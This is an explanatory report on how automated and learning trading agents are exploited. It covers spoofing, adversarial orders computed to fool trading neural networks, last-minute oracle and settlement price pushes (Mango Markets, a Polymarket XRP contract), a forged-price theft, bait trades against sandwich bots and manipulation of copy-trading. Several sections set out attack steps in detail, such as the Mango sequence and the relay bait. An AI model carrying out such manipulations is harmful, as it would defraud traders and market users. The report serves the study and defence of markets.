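Suppose a learning trader values the asset at 105 and is choosing between a bid of 99 and a bid of 101. At 99, its memory gives *A* = 8 and *R* = 4, so it estimates a two-thirds chance of success and an expected gain of 4. At 101, *A* = 10 and *R* = 2, so the chance rises to five sixths but the expected gain falls to 3.33, and the trader bids 99. A spoofer then places an order to buy 200 units at 100 and leaves it there. Once those units count as failed bids, *R* at 99 jumps to 204 and the estimated chance of success drops below 4%. The estimate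 at 101 has not changed, so the trader bids 101.

The spoofer makes low bids look as if they have no chance of being filled, so the trader pays 2 more than it needed to, even though its estimate of the asset's value has not changed.

The simulated spoofer kept an order for 200 units one price step below the best bid. The rest of the book held an average of only 12 units on each side in the smaller market, which had 28 traders, and 30 in the larger, which had 65. Prices rose in every version of the market that had learning traders, and rose more in the smaller market. The learning traders together lost an average of 184 in the smaller market, where the total possible gains from trade were about 18,400, and 238 in the larger, where they were about 43,500. Traders that ignored the book gained a little, because they could sell to learning traders at higher prices. Where learning traders were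 in the majority, the distortion tended to grow over time, because each one's high bids confirmed the others' estimates.

The spoofer gained much less than these price movements suggest. Wang and colleagues had it buy one unit cheaply, spoof, then sell. In the smaller market this earned 206.1 on average, but the same strategy without spoofing earned 201.8. In the larger market the figures were 50.5 and 46.3. The spoofer also had an unrealistic advantage, since it could react instantly to any change and its large orders never traded.

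Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, removed that advantage and looked for better spoofers. Their spoofer returned to the market only every 50 time steps on average, so its large orders sometimes traded. They also added a market maker and varied how closely it packed its orders around the asset's value. The spoofer always placed a bid for 200 units and priced its real sell order in one of three ways: one step above the estimated value, as in the earlier work; at the best fixed distance the researchers found; or at a price chosen by a trained model.

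All three spoofers made money in every market, but the two new versions earned considerably more than the old one, especially where liquidity was low. The best fixed selling price was 10 steps above the estimated value in the most liquid market and 140 steps above it in the least liquid. An attacker that succeeds in pushing the price can still waste the effort by selling at the wrong price. The old spoofer sold so cheaply that in most markets the learning traders were better off with it than without it, even though it was deceiving them.

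Liquidity protected the learning traders in two ways. The market maker's sell orders near the true value made low bids look more likely to succeed, which offset the effect of the spoofer's large order. They also competed with the spoofer's own sell order, forcing it to accept a lower price. Speed helped the spoofer more in liquid markets. Returning every 50 steps instead of about every 170 raised its profit by 34.5% in the most liquid market and 12.6% in the least liquid.

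In another simulation, from *How Many Orders Does a Spoofer Need?* (2020), spoofing became profitable once the spoof orders outnumbered the orders waiting in the book. A thin book takes fewer spoof orders to outnumber, so all three simulations suggest that thin books are easier targets. Some evidence from a real market supports this. Wang and colleagues cite research by Lee and colleagues, which used account-level records from the Korea Exchange and found that spoofers usually chose volatile shares in small companies.

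Traders can protect themselves from spoofing by ignoring the order book. Wang and colleagues tested this by letting traders choose their strategy again once the spoofer was present. Fewer of them learned from the book, but in most markets some still did. In one market with 28 traders, the share who learned from it fell from 100% to 81%. These traders gained more by learning from honest orders than they lost to the spoofer, so in most markets a spoofer can still exploit some traders even when everyone knows it is there.

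### Orders computed to fool a trained model

The traders in these simulations used a formula that an attacker could work out. An agent built around a neural network is harder to understand, but an attacker may not need to understand it. A tiny, deliberately computed change to an image can make a network misclassify it, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Three papers from 2021 applied this idea to trading, with mixed results.

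Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, added orders to recorded Nasdaq order books. Their models' input was the average of the ten best buying and ten best selling prices, weighted by the number of shares at each price. The models used 60 seconds of these averages to predict whether the price would rise, fall or stay roughly the same over the next ten seconds.

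The attacker could not change the prices in the book, but could shift their average, weighted by the number of shares, by adding shares at those prices. With 1,000 shares wanted at $9.00 and 1,000 for sale at $9.02, the average is $9.01. Another 1,000 for sale at $9.02 raises it to about $9.013, although an increase in supply would normally suggest a lower price. To choose the orders, the researchers calculated how extra shares at each price and moment would affect the model's error, added shares where they would increase it, and repeated this until the prediction changed. If all the orders traded, they would require at most $100,000. For comparison, the researchers placed random orders with a budget of more than $2 million.

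| Share and model | Normal accuracy | With random orders | With computed orders | Average capital for computed orders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ford, linear model | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Ford, simple neural network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| Ford, recurrent neural network | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 |
| Nvidia, linear model | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, simple neural network | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |
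| Nvidia, recurrent neural network | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | $5,327 |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so the models were only slightly better than chance before the attack. Goldblum and colleagues say that profitable models often beat chance by no more than a few percentage points, but they chose theirs as simple test cases, not to match the models trading firms use. The computed orders pushed the accuracy of the models for Ford far below chance while adding less than 1% to the shares in the book. Nvidia was harder to attack. It cost about $180 a share at the time, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded less, so the attacker could adjust the average only in coarse steps.

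No real attacker could have placed these orders, because choosing them required knowing the model's inner workings, the correct answer and the whole minute in advance. Goldblum and colleagues therefore tried a more realistic attack, in which they computed a single fixed sequence of orders on old data and added it to new data. They also tested whether a sequence computed on one model worked on others. A sequence computed on the simple neural network for Ford, adding 0.8% to the book, produced the attacker's chosen prediction in 36% of the cases that network would otherwise have got right. On the recurrent network, which the attacker had not seen, it succeeded in 40%.

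Anyone with an account could place orders like these, but the recording could not show how other traders would respond. No agent traded on the prediction, so the experiment did not measure the victim's loss or the attacker's profit. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) also object that the order book may have changed completely by the time the attacker's orders are in place.

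Their own attack bypassed the order book and altered the prices that three neural networks received, by about 0.02%, or 3.6 cents on a share costing about $141. The networks used 25 minutes of prices to predict whether a share would rise or fall over the next five minutes. Half of the test cases were rises and half were falls, but with the altered prices the networks predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The researchers computed each alteration from three days of data, and it still worked on later weeks, though less well as time passed. It also worked on networks other than the one they had used to compute it.

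This attack requires control of the data feed, which a dishonest broker might have, so it falls outside the definition of an economic attack. To get the same effect with real trades, an attacker would have to shift the recorded prices of a large company's shares by precise amounts, minute after minute, while everyone else kept trading. Nehemya and colleagues did not test whether that is possible. They did show that the networks' predictions could depend on price differences of a few cents, and real trades can move prices by more than that.

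*Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) came closest to a real attack, because the attacker's orders went into a simulated market where they could trade. The victim was a market maker that compared the total number of units wanted with the total for sale. It raised its buying and selling prices if demand was greater and lowered them if supply was greater, by the same percentage however small the difference. Like Timber Hill's robot, it ignored size, so it should have been easy to exploit.

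The attacker could not see the market maker's rule. It trained its own model to predict the next price movement from the public order book, worked out which changes to the book would mislead that model, and placed orders for one unit each at up to 20 price levels on each side. Most of those levels already held between 10 and 19 units. Over 5,000 simulations, the market maker's average profit fell from 177,000 to about 119,000. Random one-unit orders did nearly as much damage, reducing the average profit to about 126,000. The attacker lost about 50,000 on average, while the ordinary investors' average loss fell from 4,000 to 2,000.

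## How are oracle and settlement prices pushed?

Many programs, such as lending programs and betting contracts, act on a single price from an oracle or a settlement rule and never read an order book. An attacker who can move that price needs to know only the rule that uses it, and may not need to trade with the program while moving it.

### What the attacker has to move

The simplest oracle reads the current price in one automated market maker, so the attacker only has to move the price in that pool. In the earlier example of a pool with 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, pushing the price by 10% costs the attacker about 4,500 USDC before fees if arbitrageurs then reverse the move.

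Other oracles combine prices from several exchanges. Suppose a token trades at $1 on three exchanges that handle 50%, 30% and 20% of its volume, and an attacker doubles the price on the smallest. A volume-weighted average rises to about $1.20, or a little more, because the attacker's own purchases add to that exchange's share. The median (the middle of the three prices) stays at $1 until the attacker moves the price on a second exchange.

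*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by Dai, Jia and Yu, describes how Chainlink, a large oracle network, calculates a price. Several data firms each compute a volume-weighted average price across the exchanges they cover. Independent operators each take the median of the firms' figures, and the network publishes the median of the operators' figures. The medians protect against a firm or operator that reports a wrong number, but they do little against a real change in price, because all the firms see it.

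Arbitrage can even help an attacker move an average of many exchanges' prices with one large purchase on a single exchange. When someone buys heavily on the largest exchange, arbitrageurs push its price back down but also push prices up on the other exchanges, and prices on the smaller exchanges usually move more. Dai, Jia and Yu found that Bitcoin's price on Binance stayed within about 0.025% of Chainlink's combined price.

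Averaging the price over time makes brief pushes less effective. A push that lasts *t* seconds moves a *T*-second average by only *t*/*T* of the push's size. Suppose a program averages the pool's price over 30 minutes, or 150 Ethereum blocks of 12 seconds each, and an attacker wants to raise the average by 10%. To do this in a single block, the attacker must multiply the price by 16, which takes 6 million USDC and loses 4.5 million of it if arbitrageurs restore the price. It is cheaper to push the price up by 10% in every block. If arbitrageurs undo each push just after the oracle has read the price, the attacker loses about 4,500 USDC per block, or about 680,000 USDC over the 30 minutes.

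So the cost grows in proportion to the averaging period, and Dai, Jia and Yu cite earlier work with the same result. But this growth depends on other traders restoring the price. If nobody does, a single 10% push holds for the whole half hour, and averaging adds almost nothing to the cost.

### Mango Markets, October 2022

Mango Markets was an exchange on the Solana blockchain that also lent money. Customers could borrow against the total value of their account, including profits on positions they had not yet closed. On October 11, 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg used this rule to withdraw more than $110 million of other customers' deposits:

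1. Eisenberg put about $5 million into each of two accounts.
2. One account sold the other perpetual futures (contracts that follow a price and never expire) on 483 million MNGO, Mango's own token, at about 3.8 cents each. The position was worth roughly $18 million.
3. Eisenberg then bought MNGO on the outside exchanges from which Mango's oracles took their price. There was little for sale, and at its peak the price reached 91 cents.
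4. At 91 cents, the account that had bought the futures showed a profit of about $420 million. Eisenberg borrowed dollar tokens, Bitcoin and other assets against it and withdrew them.

Whatever one account gained on the futures, the other lost. But the losing account held only $5 million, and Eisenberg could abandon it. The $420 million profit was therefore a claim on an account that could never pay, yet Mango's program counted it in full as collateral. When the buying stopped, MNGO's price fell back, the profit vanished, and Mango was left with the unpaid loans.

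Eisenberg later returned about $67 million under a deal that Mango's token holders approved. A jury convicted him over these trades in 2024, and the judge threw out the verdict the next year.

People had traded MNGO at the prices the oracles reported, so the case passes the report's test for an economic attack. Combining prices from several exchanges gave little protection because MNGO was thinly traded on all of them. As in the WBTC case that BlockSec reconstructed, the attacker cashed out through the loans.

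### The XRP contract of January 17, 2026

On Polymarket, an "up" share pays $1 if a coin's price at the end of a set period is at least as high as at the start, and nothing otherwise. A trader who holds these shares therefore only needs to push the final price from just below the starting price to just above it for each share to pay $1 instead of nothing.

One contract covered XRP, a large cryptocurrency, from 12:45 to 1:00 p.m. New York time on Saturday, January 17, 2026. A trader known as @a4385 kept buying "up" shares although XRP had slipped by about 0.3%, according to MEXC's *Trader wins $233K betting on XRP's 5% drop on Polymarket*, which is based on a thread by another Polymarket user, PredictTrader. By the tenth minute, an "up" share cost around 70 cents.

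The bots on the other side sold more shares as the price rose. This was sensible by their own models, since 70 cents is a very good price for a share that will probably expire worthless. The trader ended up with about 77,000 shares at an average of 48 cents.

Two minutes before the contract ended, a Binance wallet that PredictTrader linked to the trader bought about $1 million of XRP and raised its price by 0.5%. The contract settled as "up", and the trader then sold the XRP. Struct reproduces the rules of a similar four-hour XRP contract, under which only Chainlink's price counts. If the same rule applied here, the purchase on Binance must have raised Chainlink's combined price too.

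Moving the market reportedly cost $6,200. That is plausible, because a trader who bought $1 million of XRP at 0.5% above the old price and then sold it at the old price would lose $5,000 before fees.

The reported profit of $233,000 does not fit the other figures. The shares cost about $37,000 and paid out $77,000, so the trader gained $40,000, or just under $34,000 after the cost of the push. Even the entire payout was only a third of the reported profit. To earn $233,000 at a profit of 52 cents a share, the trader would have needed about 450,000 shares.

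CoinMarketCap's *Polymarket Trader Nets $233K Exploiting Weekend Liquidity* suggests a likely explanation. It reports that the trader repeated the tactic in several quiet weekend markets, so the $233,000 may be the total for all of them. But neither article breaks the figure down, and MEXC attributes all of it to the one contract. Both rely on PredictTrader's account, and CoinMarketCap places the trades "late Saturday night", although the contract ran just after midday in New York. The best estimate for the XRP contract alone is about $34,000.

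On those numbers, a failed push would have lost the trader both the $37,000 stake and the $6,200, so the tactic had to succeed at least 56% of the time to break even.

Some owners shut their bots down in time. According to PredictTrader, other bots lost their entire balances, including one that lost a year of profits. The bots' estimate of XRP's chances did not account for how a buyer of 77,000 shares might affect XRP's price.

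### A model of the last-minute push

Dai, Jia and Yu set out to explain when such a push pays and who ends up bearing the cost. Their model follows one contract through four steps. In their worked example, an asset turns out to be worth either $1 more or $1 less than its starting price, with equal probability:

1. Someone buys an "up" contract for 50 cents. The buyer is usually an ordinary customer but occasionally a manipulator.
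2. One order arrives in the spot market, where people trade the asset itself. With a probability of 30%, it comes from someone who knows the asset's true value. Otherwise it is a random purchase or sale. A purchase raises the price by 30 cents and a sale lowers it by 30 cents.
3. A last order arrives just before the close. If a manipulator bought the contract, only the manipulator can trade now. Otherwise this step works like the previous one.
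4. The contract pays $1 if the price has ended above its starting level. The model adds a random error of up to 10 cents, because the oracle also reads exchanges that the manipulator does not control.

If the first spot order was a purchase, the contract will pay anyway and the manipulator does nothing. If it was a sale, the manipulator buys. In a market without manipulators, that late purchase would return the price to its starting level and give the contract a 50% chance of paying. But the spot market maker knows the buyer may be a manipulator, so the price ends 2.6 cents below its starting level and the contract has only a 37% chance of paying.

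The manipulator overpays for the asset by 27 cents and gains a 37% chance of $1, so the push is worth about 10 cents. Averaged over both cases, the manipulator makes about 5 cents on each contract. Pushes have less effect when they are frequent, so by the formulas, the most profitable frequency is only about 4% of contracts in this example.

Ordinary customers lose money even when no manipulator is present. After an early sale, a genuine late purchase moves the price less, so their contract, which still cost them 50 cents, pays out 47% of the time instead of 50%. The contract's market maker cannot lower the price to make up for this, because if it sold both "up" and "down" for less than 50 cents each, anyone could buy the pair and collect a guaranteed $1.

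Under the same formulas, about 73% of the ordinary customers' loss goes to the contract's market maker, 20% to the cost of pushing the spot price, and 7% to the manipulator. The market maker's share depends on how many orders arrive before the close, and it is zero if that number is even.

A manipulator has fewer chances to profit from a longer contract, because more orders tend to move the price too far from its starting level for one purchase to matter. A push can be profitable in 50% of cases when one ordinary order comes before the last step, in 34% when three do, and in about 10% when fifteen do.

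### What changed when five-minute contracts began

Polymarket launched fifteen-minute Bitcoin contracts on October 9, 2025, four-hour ones six days later, and five-minute ones on February 12, 2026. Dai, Jia and Yu used the launches as a natural experiment, comparing Bitcoin trading on Binance in the 100 days before any of these contracts existed with the 56 days after the five-minute contract began.

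Trading in the contracts was small compared with trading in the market that settled them. In the median five-minute round, people traded about 105,000 contracts, each paying at most $1, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin was traded on Binance. But a manipulator only has to move the price in the last few seconds, and in half of all rounds Bitcoin's price moved by less than 0.066% from start to finish.

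After the launch, the gap between purchases and sales in the last ten seconds of a round grew by about 50% relative to the rest of the round. Price moves in those seconds became 15% larger. About a tenth of the move then reversed within ten seconds, which had not happened before the launch.

Other things could have changed between the autumn and the spring, so it is more informative to compare rounds after the launch with each other. If people were pushing the price on purpose, they should have done it mainly when the result was still open. In about 6% of rounds, the result was still open ten seconds before the end, with an "up" share costing between 40 and 60 cents. The late jump in one-sided trading was 3.9 times as large in these rounds as in the others, and a quarter of the price move reversed.

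The reversal is good evidence that some of the late trading was not a response to news about Bitcoin. But most of the price move remained half a minute later, even in the near-even rounds. Ordinary trading must account for part of the move, unless the market was slow to reverse the pushes.

As near-even rounds came to a close, market makers' waiting orders near the current price grew by about 19% on Binance relative to other rounds, but shrank by 64% on Polymarket. A buyer who knows nothing about Bitcoin's value poses little risk to a market maker on Binance, but on Polymarket the same buyer may be about to decide the bet.

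### Overturning a near-certain bet

To find the rounds with the largest pushes, Dai, Jia and Yu divided net purchases or sales in the last ten seconds by the typical figure for ten-second intervals earlier in the round. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 rounds, "manipulated". The cut-off is a convention, so the count doesn't estimate how many rounds someone manipulated.

In 304 of these rounds, the late trading went against a side that Polymarket's traders had given at least a 90% chance. That side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% for such favourites in normal rounds. Someone who had bought the other side for less than 10 cents a share would have collected an average of 34 cents a share.

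A large late order pushes the price in the direction of the trade, whatever the trader's motive. These results therefore show that late trading could reverse the outcome of a nearly settled bet, but not that the trader intended this.

### Who gained and who paid

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so the researchers could calculate each wallet's profit. They called a wallet a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the "manipulated" rounds and made a total of at least $2,000 in them. They classed any other wallet as a market maker if it traded almost continuously, mostly through waiting orders, and finished each round with nearly equal holdings of "up" and "down".

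| Group | Wallets | Result in "manipulated" rounds | Result in other rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labelled manipulators | 821 | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Everyone else | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

Market-making bots bore about 8% of the net losses in these rounds and made a profit overall, so they were not the main victims in this market. In the XRP case, by contrast, bots kept selling up to a price of 70 cents. By the spring, market makers were withdrawing their orders when a push was most likely.

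The last group, which the researchers call "retail/other", includes software as well as people. Bitquery's *Polymarket built a casino. Almost all of the players have left* (2026) covers one week of August trading in Polymarket's short-term price bets. The typical stake in the round it describes was under $3, but 1,554 wallets bet on more than 500 separate markets that week, and the wallet with the largest loss traded in more than 15,000. No person trades in that many markets by hand, though it is unknown how much of the $7.6 million was lost by bots.

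Dai, Jia and Yu labelled wallets as manipulators based on their profits, so that group was bound to show a gain and the other two groups a combined loss. A market maker that earned $2,000 in these rounds would be labelled a manipulator. The researchers acknowledge that a wallet could pass their filter through luck. They take the group's failure to profit in other rounds as a sign that its profits came from manipulation, but wallets that were just lucky would also break even in other rounds.

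No record connects these wallets to the accounts that pushed Bitcoin's price on Binance. Some of the wallets may belong to traders who saw Binance's price jump and bought the winning side before Polymarket's price caught up. If the wallets' owners did push the price, the $8.2 million overstates their profit because it doesn't subtract Polymarket's fees or whatever they lost trading Bitcoin.

### Could it have been hedging?

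A market maker that has sold many "up" shares loses money if Bitcoin rises, and it can protect itself by buying Bitcoin. Enough of this buying could push the price above the level at which "up" shares pay out, even if no one intends to manipulate it.

Dai, Jia and Yu give two reasons to doubt this. First, when one side is almost certain to win, a small move in Bitcoin barely changes the value of a share, so the market maker has almost nothing to hedge. Yet large late trades overturned a third of the near-certain bets they went against. Second, market makers built up their exposure gradually, to about 1,350 shares by the last ten seconds, but there was almost no matching trade in Bitcoin during the first 215 seconds, compared with about $1.7 million in the last ten.

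The first argument is stronger. A market maker might put off hedging until the end. In a near-even round, a tiny price move decides the whole payout, so even a small exposure can call for a large hedge. Hedging could therefore explain part of the late trading in those rounds, but in near-certain rounds it could only add to a price move that something else had started.

### Settling on a 60-second average

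The first version of the study appeared on June 30, 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later. On August 7, Polymarket began settling its five-minute Bitcoin contracts on average prices instead of single prices. It used a 30-second average for the first week and has used a 60-second average since August 14, for both the starting and final prices. A push confined to the last ten seconds now moves the final price by a sixth as much as before.

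The latest version of the study, dated November 2026, compares the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the 60-second rule. One-sided trading in the last ten seconds was 30% higher before the change than it had been before any of the contracts existed, and 13% higher under the new rule. Late price moves returned to their earlier size, and late trading was no longer heavier in near-even rounds.

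The clearest difference between the old and new rules is how often the less likely side won. The researchers used the same threshold for a large push under both rules. They measured the odds just before the final price began to form, which was 10 seconds before the end under the old rule and 60 seconds before the end under the new one.

| Favourite's chance according to the market | Old rule: underdog wins with a push | Old rule: normal rounds | New rule: underdog wins with a push | New rule: normal rounds |
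|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50–60% | 66.3% | 40.4% | 23.5% | 46.3% |
| 60–70% | 58.8% | 32.2% | 16.0% | 32.9% |
| 70–80% | 49.4% | 18.5% | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| 80–90% | 49.2% | 10.2% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| 90–100% | 27.1% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The researchers also applied their profit filter to the 79 days before the change and tracked the 921 wallets it selected. These wallets had made $7.4 million in rounds with a large push. After the change, the 323 that were still trading made a total of $8,000 in such rounds. This is weak evidence on its own, because wallets selected for profits that came from luck would also have stopped winning.

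People were betting less by then, which may have made pushing less attractive. According to Bitquery, monthly volume across all of Polymarket's short-term price contracts fell from $1.12 billion in March to $420 million in July. But smaller potential profits cannot explain why the large pushes that still took place stopped changing results, while the new rule can.

Manipulators could have responded by spreading their purchases over the whole minute. Some trading did move earlier, but Dai, Jia and Yu found that this earlier trading was not concentrated in near-even rounds and transferred no more money than usual.

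Bitcoin is the most heavily traded cryptocurrency, and a minute gives other traders plenty of time to push the price back. The same one-minute average might have done little in the XRP case, because the trader bought two minutes before the end and the price apparently stayed up until the contract settled. That contract also ran for fifteen minutes. In Bitcoin contracts of that length, the researchers found only a 7% increase in late one-sided trading and no detectable effect on the price. How long a contract or an average must be to prevent manipulation depends on how quickly other traders in that market correct a false move.

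### When someone forges the price

Averaging prices would not have prevented the theft from Ostium on July 15, 2026. Ostium is an exchange on the Arbitrum blockchain where people make leveraged bets on currencies, commodities, stock indexes and Bitcoin. Rekt's *Ostium* explains that assets like gold and the S&P 500 have no pool on the blockchain from which to read a price. Ostium instead relied on signed price reports from outside, and its program accepted any report with an authorised signature.

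The Ostium attacker submitted false price reports with valid signatures. According to DeFi Prime's *The Ostium Exploit*, the attacker opened a bet on Bitcoin at a reported price of $5,000, closed it near the true price of $60,000, and turned about 1,000 USDC into $11.86 million. QuillAudits' *Ostium $23.75M Price Report Signer Compromise Exploit (Explained)* (2026) puts Ostium's total loss at 23,752,746 USDC. The money came from the shared fund that pays winning traders.

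Ostium's own investigation found that the attacker had broken into its off-chain systems and that its smart contracts had no flaw, according to The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit*. The security firm Halborn (2026) reports that the attacker had obtained an oracle's private key.

Halborn calls this "oracle manipulation", a term people also use for the Mango trades, but the two attacks have little in common. Eisenberg had to buy MNGO until its price really rose. Nobody sold Bitcoin for $5,000 in July 2026, and pushing its price that low through trading would have been practically impossible. A deep market makes it expensive to move the real price, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can sign a false one.

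## How are agents lured into bad trades?

Some attackers show an agent a trade that looks profitable, rather than manipulating the market price. Once the agent has committed its money, the attacker changes the conditions that would have made the trade profitable, or sells before the agent can. These bait trades work well against agents that search for opportunities, because their owners have built them to act fast on anything that fits a pattern.

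### The April 2023 attack on sandwich bots

On April 2, 2023, several bots that carried out sandwich attacks on Ethereum were lured into bad trades. Such bots rely on intermediaries to keep their trades in the order that a sandwich needs. A bot sends its trades as a bundle to a builder, which assembles a block from many bundles and passes it to a relay. The validator is the computer whose turn it is to add a block to the blockchain. The relay first shows it only a short summary of the block, called the header. The relay reveals the trades only after the validator has signed the header, because a validator that could read them earlier could rearrange them for its own profit.

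Prosecutors charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, whom a judge has since acquitted, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. cryptonewz's *How MIT Brothers Allegedly Cheated a Noxious-But-Accepted Ethereum Practice for $25M* (2024) reports that the indictment described a plan with four stages, named "The Bait", "Unblinding the block", "The Search" and "The Propagation". Put together with the technical accounts, the alleged sequence was as follows:

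1. The brothers posted test baits to learn how the bots of three particular traders behaved, according to CoinDesk's *Brothers Accused of $25M Ethereum Exploit as U.S. Reveals Fraud Charges* (2024).
2. They set up 16 validators, each with a deposit of 32 ETH, or roughly $1 million in all. Ethereum picks validators at random, so having more of them meant a shorter wait for a turn.
3. When a turn came, they placed at least eight purchases in the public queue. The bots prepared to sandwich them by spending about $25 million on the same tokens first.
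4. The brothers' validator signed a header containing false information. The relay revealed the block's contents anyway.
5. The brothers built a new block. It kept the bots' purchases but replaced the baits with sales of the same tokens, which took the bots' money out of the pools. The bots' own sales then failed.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* describes an attack that took months to plan and about 12 seconds, or one Ethereum block, to carry out. The brothers had to time the baits for their own block, because in anyone else's the bots would have sandwiched them at a profit.

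BlockSec's *Harvesting MEV Bots by Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Flashbots Relay* (2024) puts the total loss nearer $20 million and reconstructs one of the trades. The bait was an order to spend 0.35 WETH (ETH in token form), about $700, on a token named STG. The order had no slippage limit, so a bot that bought the STG first could keep nearly all of the $700. The pool held only 4.5 STG, worth about $3, and 0.005 WETH. The bot paid 2,454 WETH, about $5 million, for the 4.5 STG. The attacker then sold 158 STG, worth about $105, to the pool and received the 2,454 WETH.

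The attacker needed so few tokens because the bot had left almost no STG in the pool. Under the constant-product formula, selling one STG would have brought back all but about 0.02 WETH.

The bot had risked about 7,000 times what it stood to gain. At that ratio, the strategy loses money if the exit fails more than once in 7,000 attempts. According to BlockSec, the bot was designed on the assumption that nobody would see its purchase before the whole bundle was on the blockchain. The attacker took less risk, because the contract that placed the bait would reverse the purchase and recover the 0.35 WETH if no bot responded.

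The prosecution and defence disagree about how thinly the tokens traded. The indictment, as quoted in Blockworks' *DOJ charges 2 brothers tied to $25M attack on MEV bots*, calls them "particularly illiquid". Steptoe's *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024) replies that they traded widely on several exchanges. Both can be true, since a widely traded token can still have some pools that are nearly empty.

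### What the bait did and what the bug did

The *Post mortem* from Flashbots, which maintains the relay software, explains the flaw. The relay checked that the validator had signed a header, but not that the header was valid. The network rejected the block when the relay tried to publish it, but the relay revealed the trades anyway.

Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, reports that the false information in the header had no effect on the relay's behaviour, but it did help the attacker. Normally the relay publishes its own version of the block, and a validator that publishes a different one has to race against it. Here the network had already rejected the relay's version, so the attacker's block had no competitor.

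The attacker needed this bug to make the switch, and the bots would otherwise have profited from the baits. The attacker could still have taken apart any sandwiches that happened to be in the block without setting baits, but ordinary orders usually have slippage limits, so there would probably have been far less to take than the millions the baits made available.

Only the baits pass the two-part test for an economic attack, since the bots read real pending orders and followed their own rules. Seeing the block early fails the test because it depended on faulty software.

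Relays began installing a fix within half a day, and now publish a block before revealing it to the validator. While investigating, the relay teams found another way for a validator to get the same early look. A validator with two turns in a row could request the first block so late that the block missed its turn, then use its contents in the second turn. Relays responded by refusing to reveal a block more than three seconds into a turn. Flashbots concedes that relays cannot tell a dishonest validator from a slow but honest one. An attacker could pair similar bait with any flaw that lets someone break up a bundle.

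An earlier trap relied on a deceptive token rather than a flaw in the relay. Steptoe's motion describes the token, called Salmonella, which a trader created in 2021 to catch sandwich bots. When anyone except its owner traded it, the token's code delivered only 10% of the expected amount but signalled that it had delivered everything. The trader opened a pool and posted bait purchases. Bots bought ahead of them, received a tenth of what they had paid for, and could not complete their sales. A press report cited in the motion puts the trader's profit at $250,000. One victim then built a similar trap and caught more bots.

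Salmonella is less purely an economic attack than the 2023 baits, because the token misreported what it had delivered. A bot could have protected itself by simulating the purchase and then checking its own balance.

### Copying a wallet that looks successful

A copy-trading agent buys when a chosen wallet buys and sells when it sells. Copy trading is popular for meme coins, which are cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes. Anyone can create one quickly. Sites such as GMGN rank wallets by past returns and let customers copy one automatically.

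A copier is at a disadvantage even if the wallet's owner is honest. Pump.fun, the largest site for launching meme coins on the Solana blockchain, sets prices with a constant-product formula. Suppose a coin's formula starts from 100 SOL (Solana's currency) and 1,000,000 coins:

| Trade | Leader | Copier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Buys 100,000 coins, leader first | pays 11.11 SOL | pays 13.89 SOL |
| Sells 100,000 coins, leader first | receives 13.89 SOL | receives 11.11 SOL |
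| Result before fees | +25% | −20% |

The copier breaks even only if other people buy another 100,000 coins, for 17.86 SOL, before the leader sells. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) uses the term "imitation penalty" for the gap between the leader's and the copier's returns. It proves that an agent that copies every trade immediately always earns less than the wallet it follows.

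A wallet can also build a winning record this way with no skill at picking coins. The 25% gain in the example is real and publicly visible, but it came entirely from the copier. A better-looking record attracts more copiers, and their purchases pay for the next gain.

Manipulators also hide how much of a coin they own. If a coin's creator openly buys a large share at launch, pump.fun displays the holding and copiers can stay away. So the creator sends money to several new wallets, which look like independent buyers, and uses a program to buy through them, either in the same block as the launch or gradually. Once copiers have bought the coin, the creator sells to them from all the wallets at the same time. Other manipulators use "sniper" bots, which buy someone else's new coin within about two seconds of its launch.

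Bots can also fake demand. Each trade on pump.fun moves the coin's name to the front page, so a "bump" bot repeatedly buys and sells the same amount to keep it there. Other bots post enthusiastic comments. This activity can make a coin look liquid, but the bump bot's trades cancel out, so they create no lasting demand for copiers to sell into.

Luo and colleagues collected the trading histories and comments of 6,000 coins and looked for four kinds of bot. They flagged a launch as bundled if any wallet other than the creator's bought in the first block, and as sniped if one bought in the next five blocks. They used a language model to judge the comments. For bump bots, they divided the number of matching purchases and sales by one plus the change in the number of coins held, and flagged scores of 50 or more. This last test is easy to evade, because a bot that kept ten coins, worth a tiny fraction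 of a cent, would cut its score by a factor of 11. They had no reliable way to detect gradual purchases through hidden wallets, although they looked for suspiciously regular price charts.

About a quarter of the coins had bundled launches, and snipers were widespread. Neither made much difference to how high a coin's price rose or how long it took to collapse, so the researchers concluded that these bots mainly shift profits from slower traders to faster ones. Coins with bump or comment bots rose higher and took longer to collapse. That could mean fake attention works, or that bots gather around coins that are already popular.

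The researchers then built a copy-trading system from three agents running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One agent judged the wallet, another the coin, and the third the timing. Each received worked examples of how to reason about its task. The system combined their answers to predict whether a wallet's first purchase of a coin would be profitable. The researchers kept the most recent 15% of the data for testing.

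Given one profitable and one unprofitable purchase, the system scored the profitable one higher about 72% of the time, and a conventional statistical model did slightly better. But the wallets that the agents selected earned an average of 14% per coin, and copying them would have earned 3%. Copying the wallets chosen by any other method tested would have lost money. Without the agent that judged coins and looked for bots, copying the system's choices would have lost about 6%.

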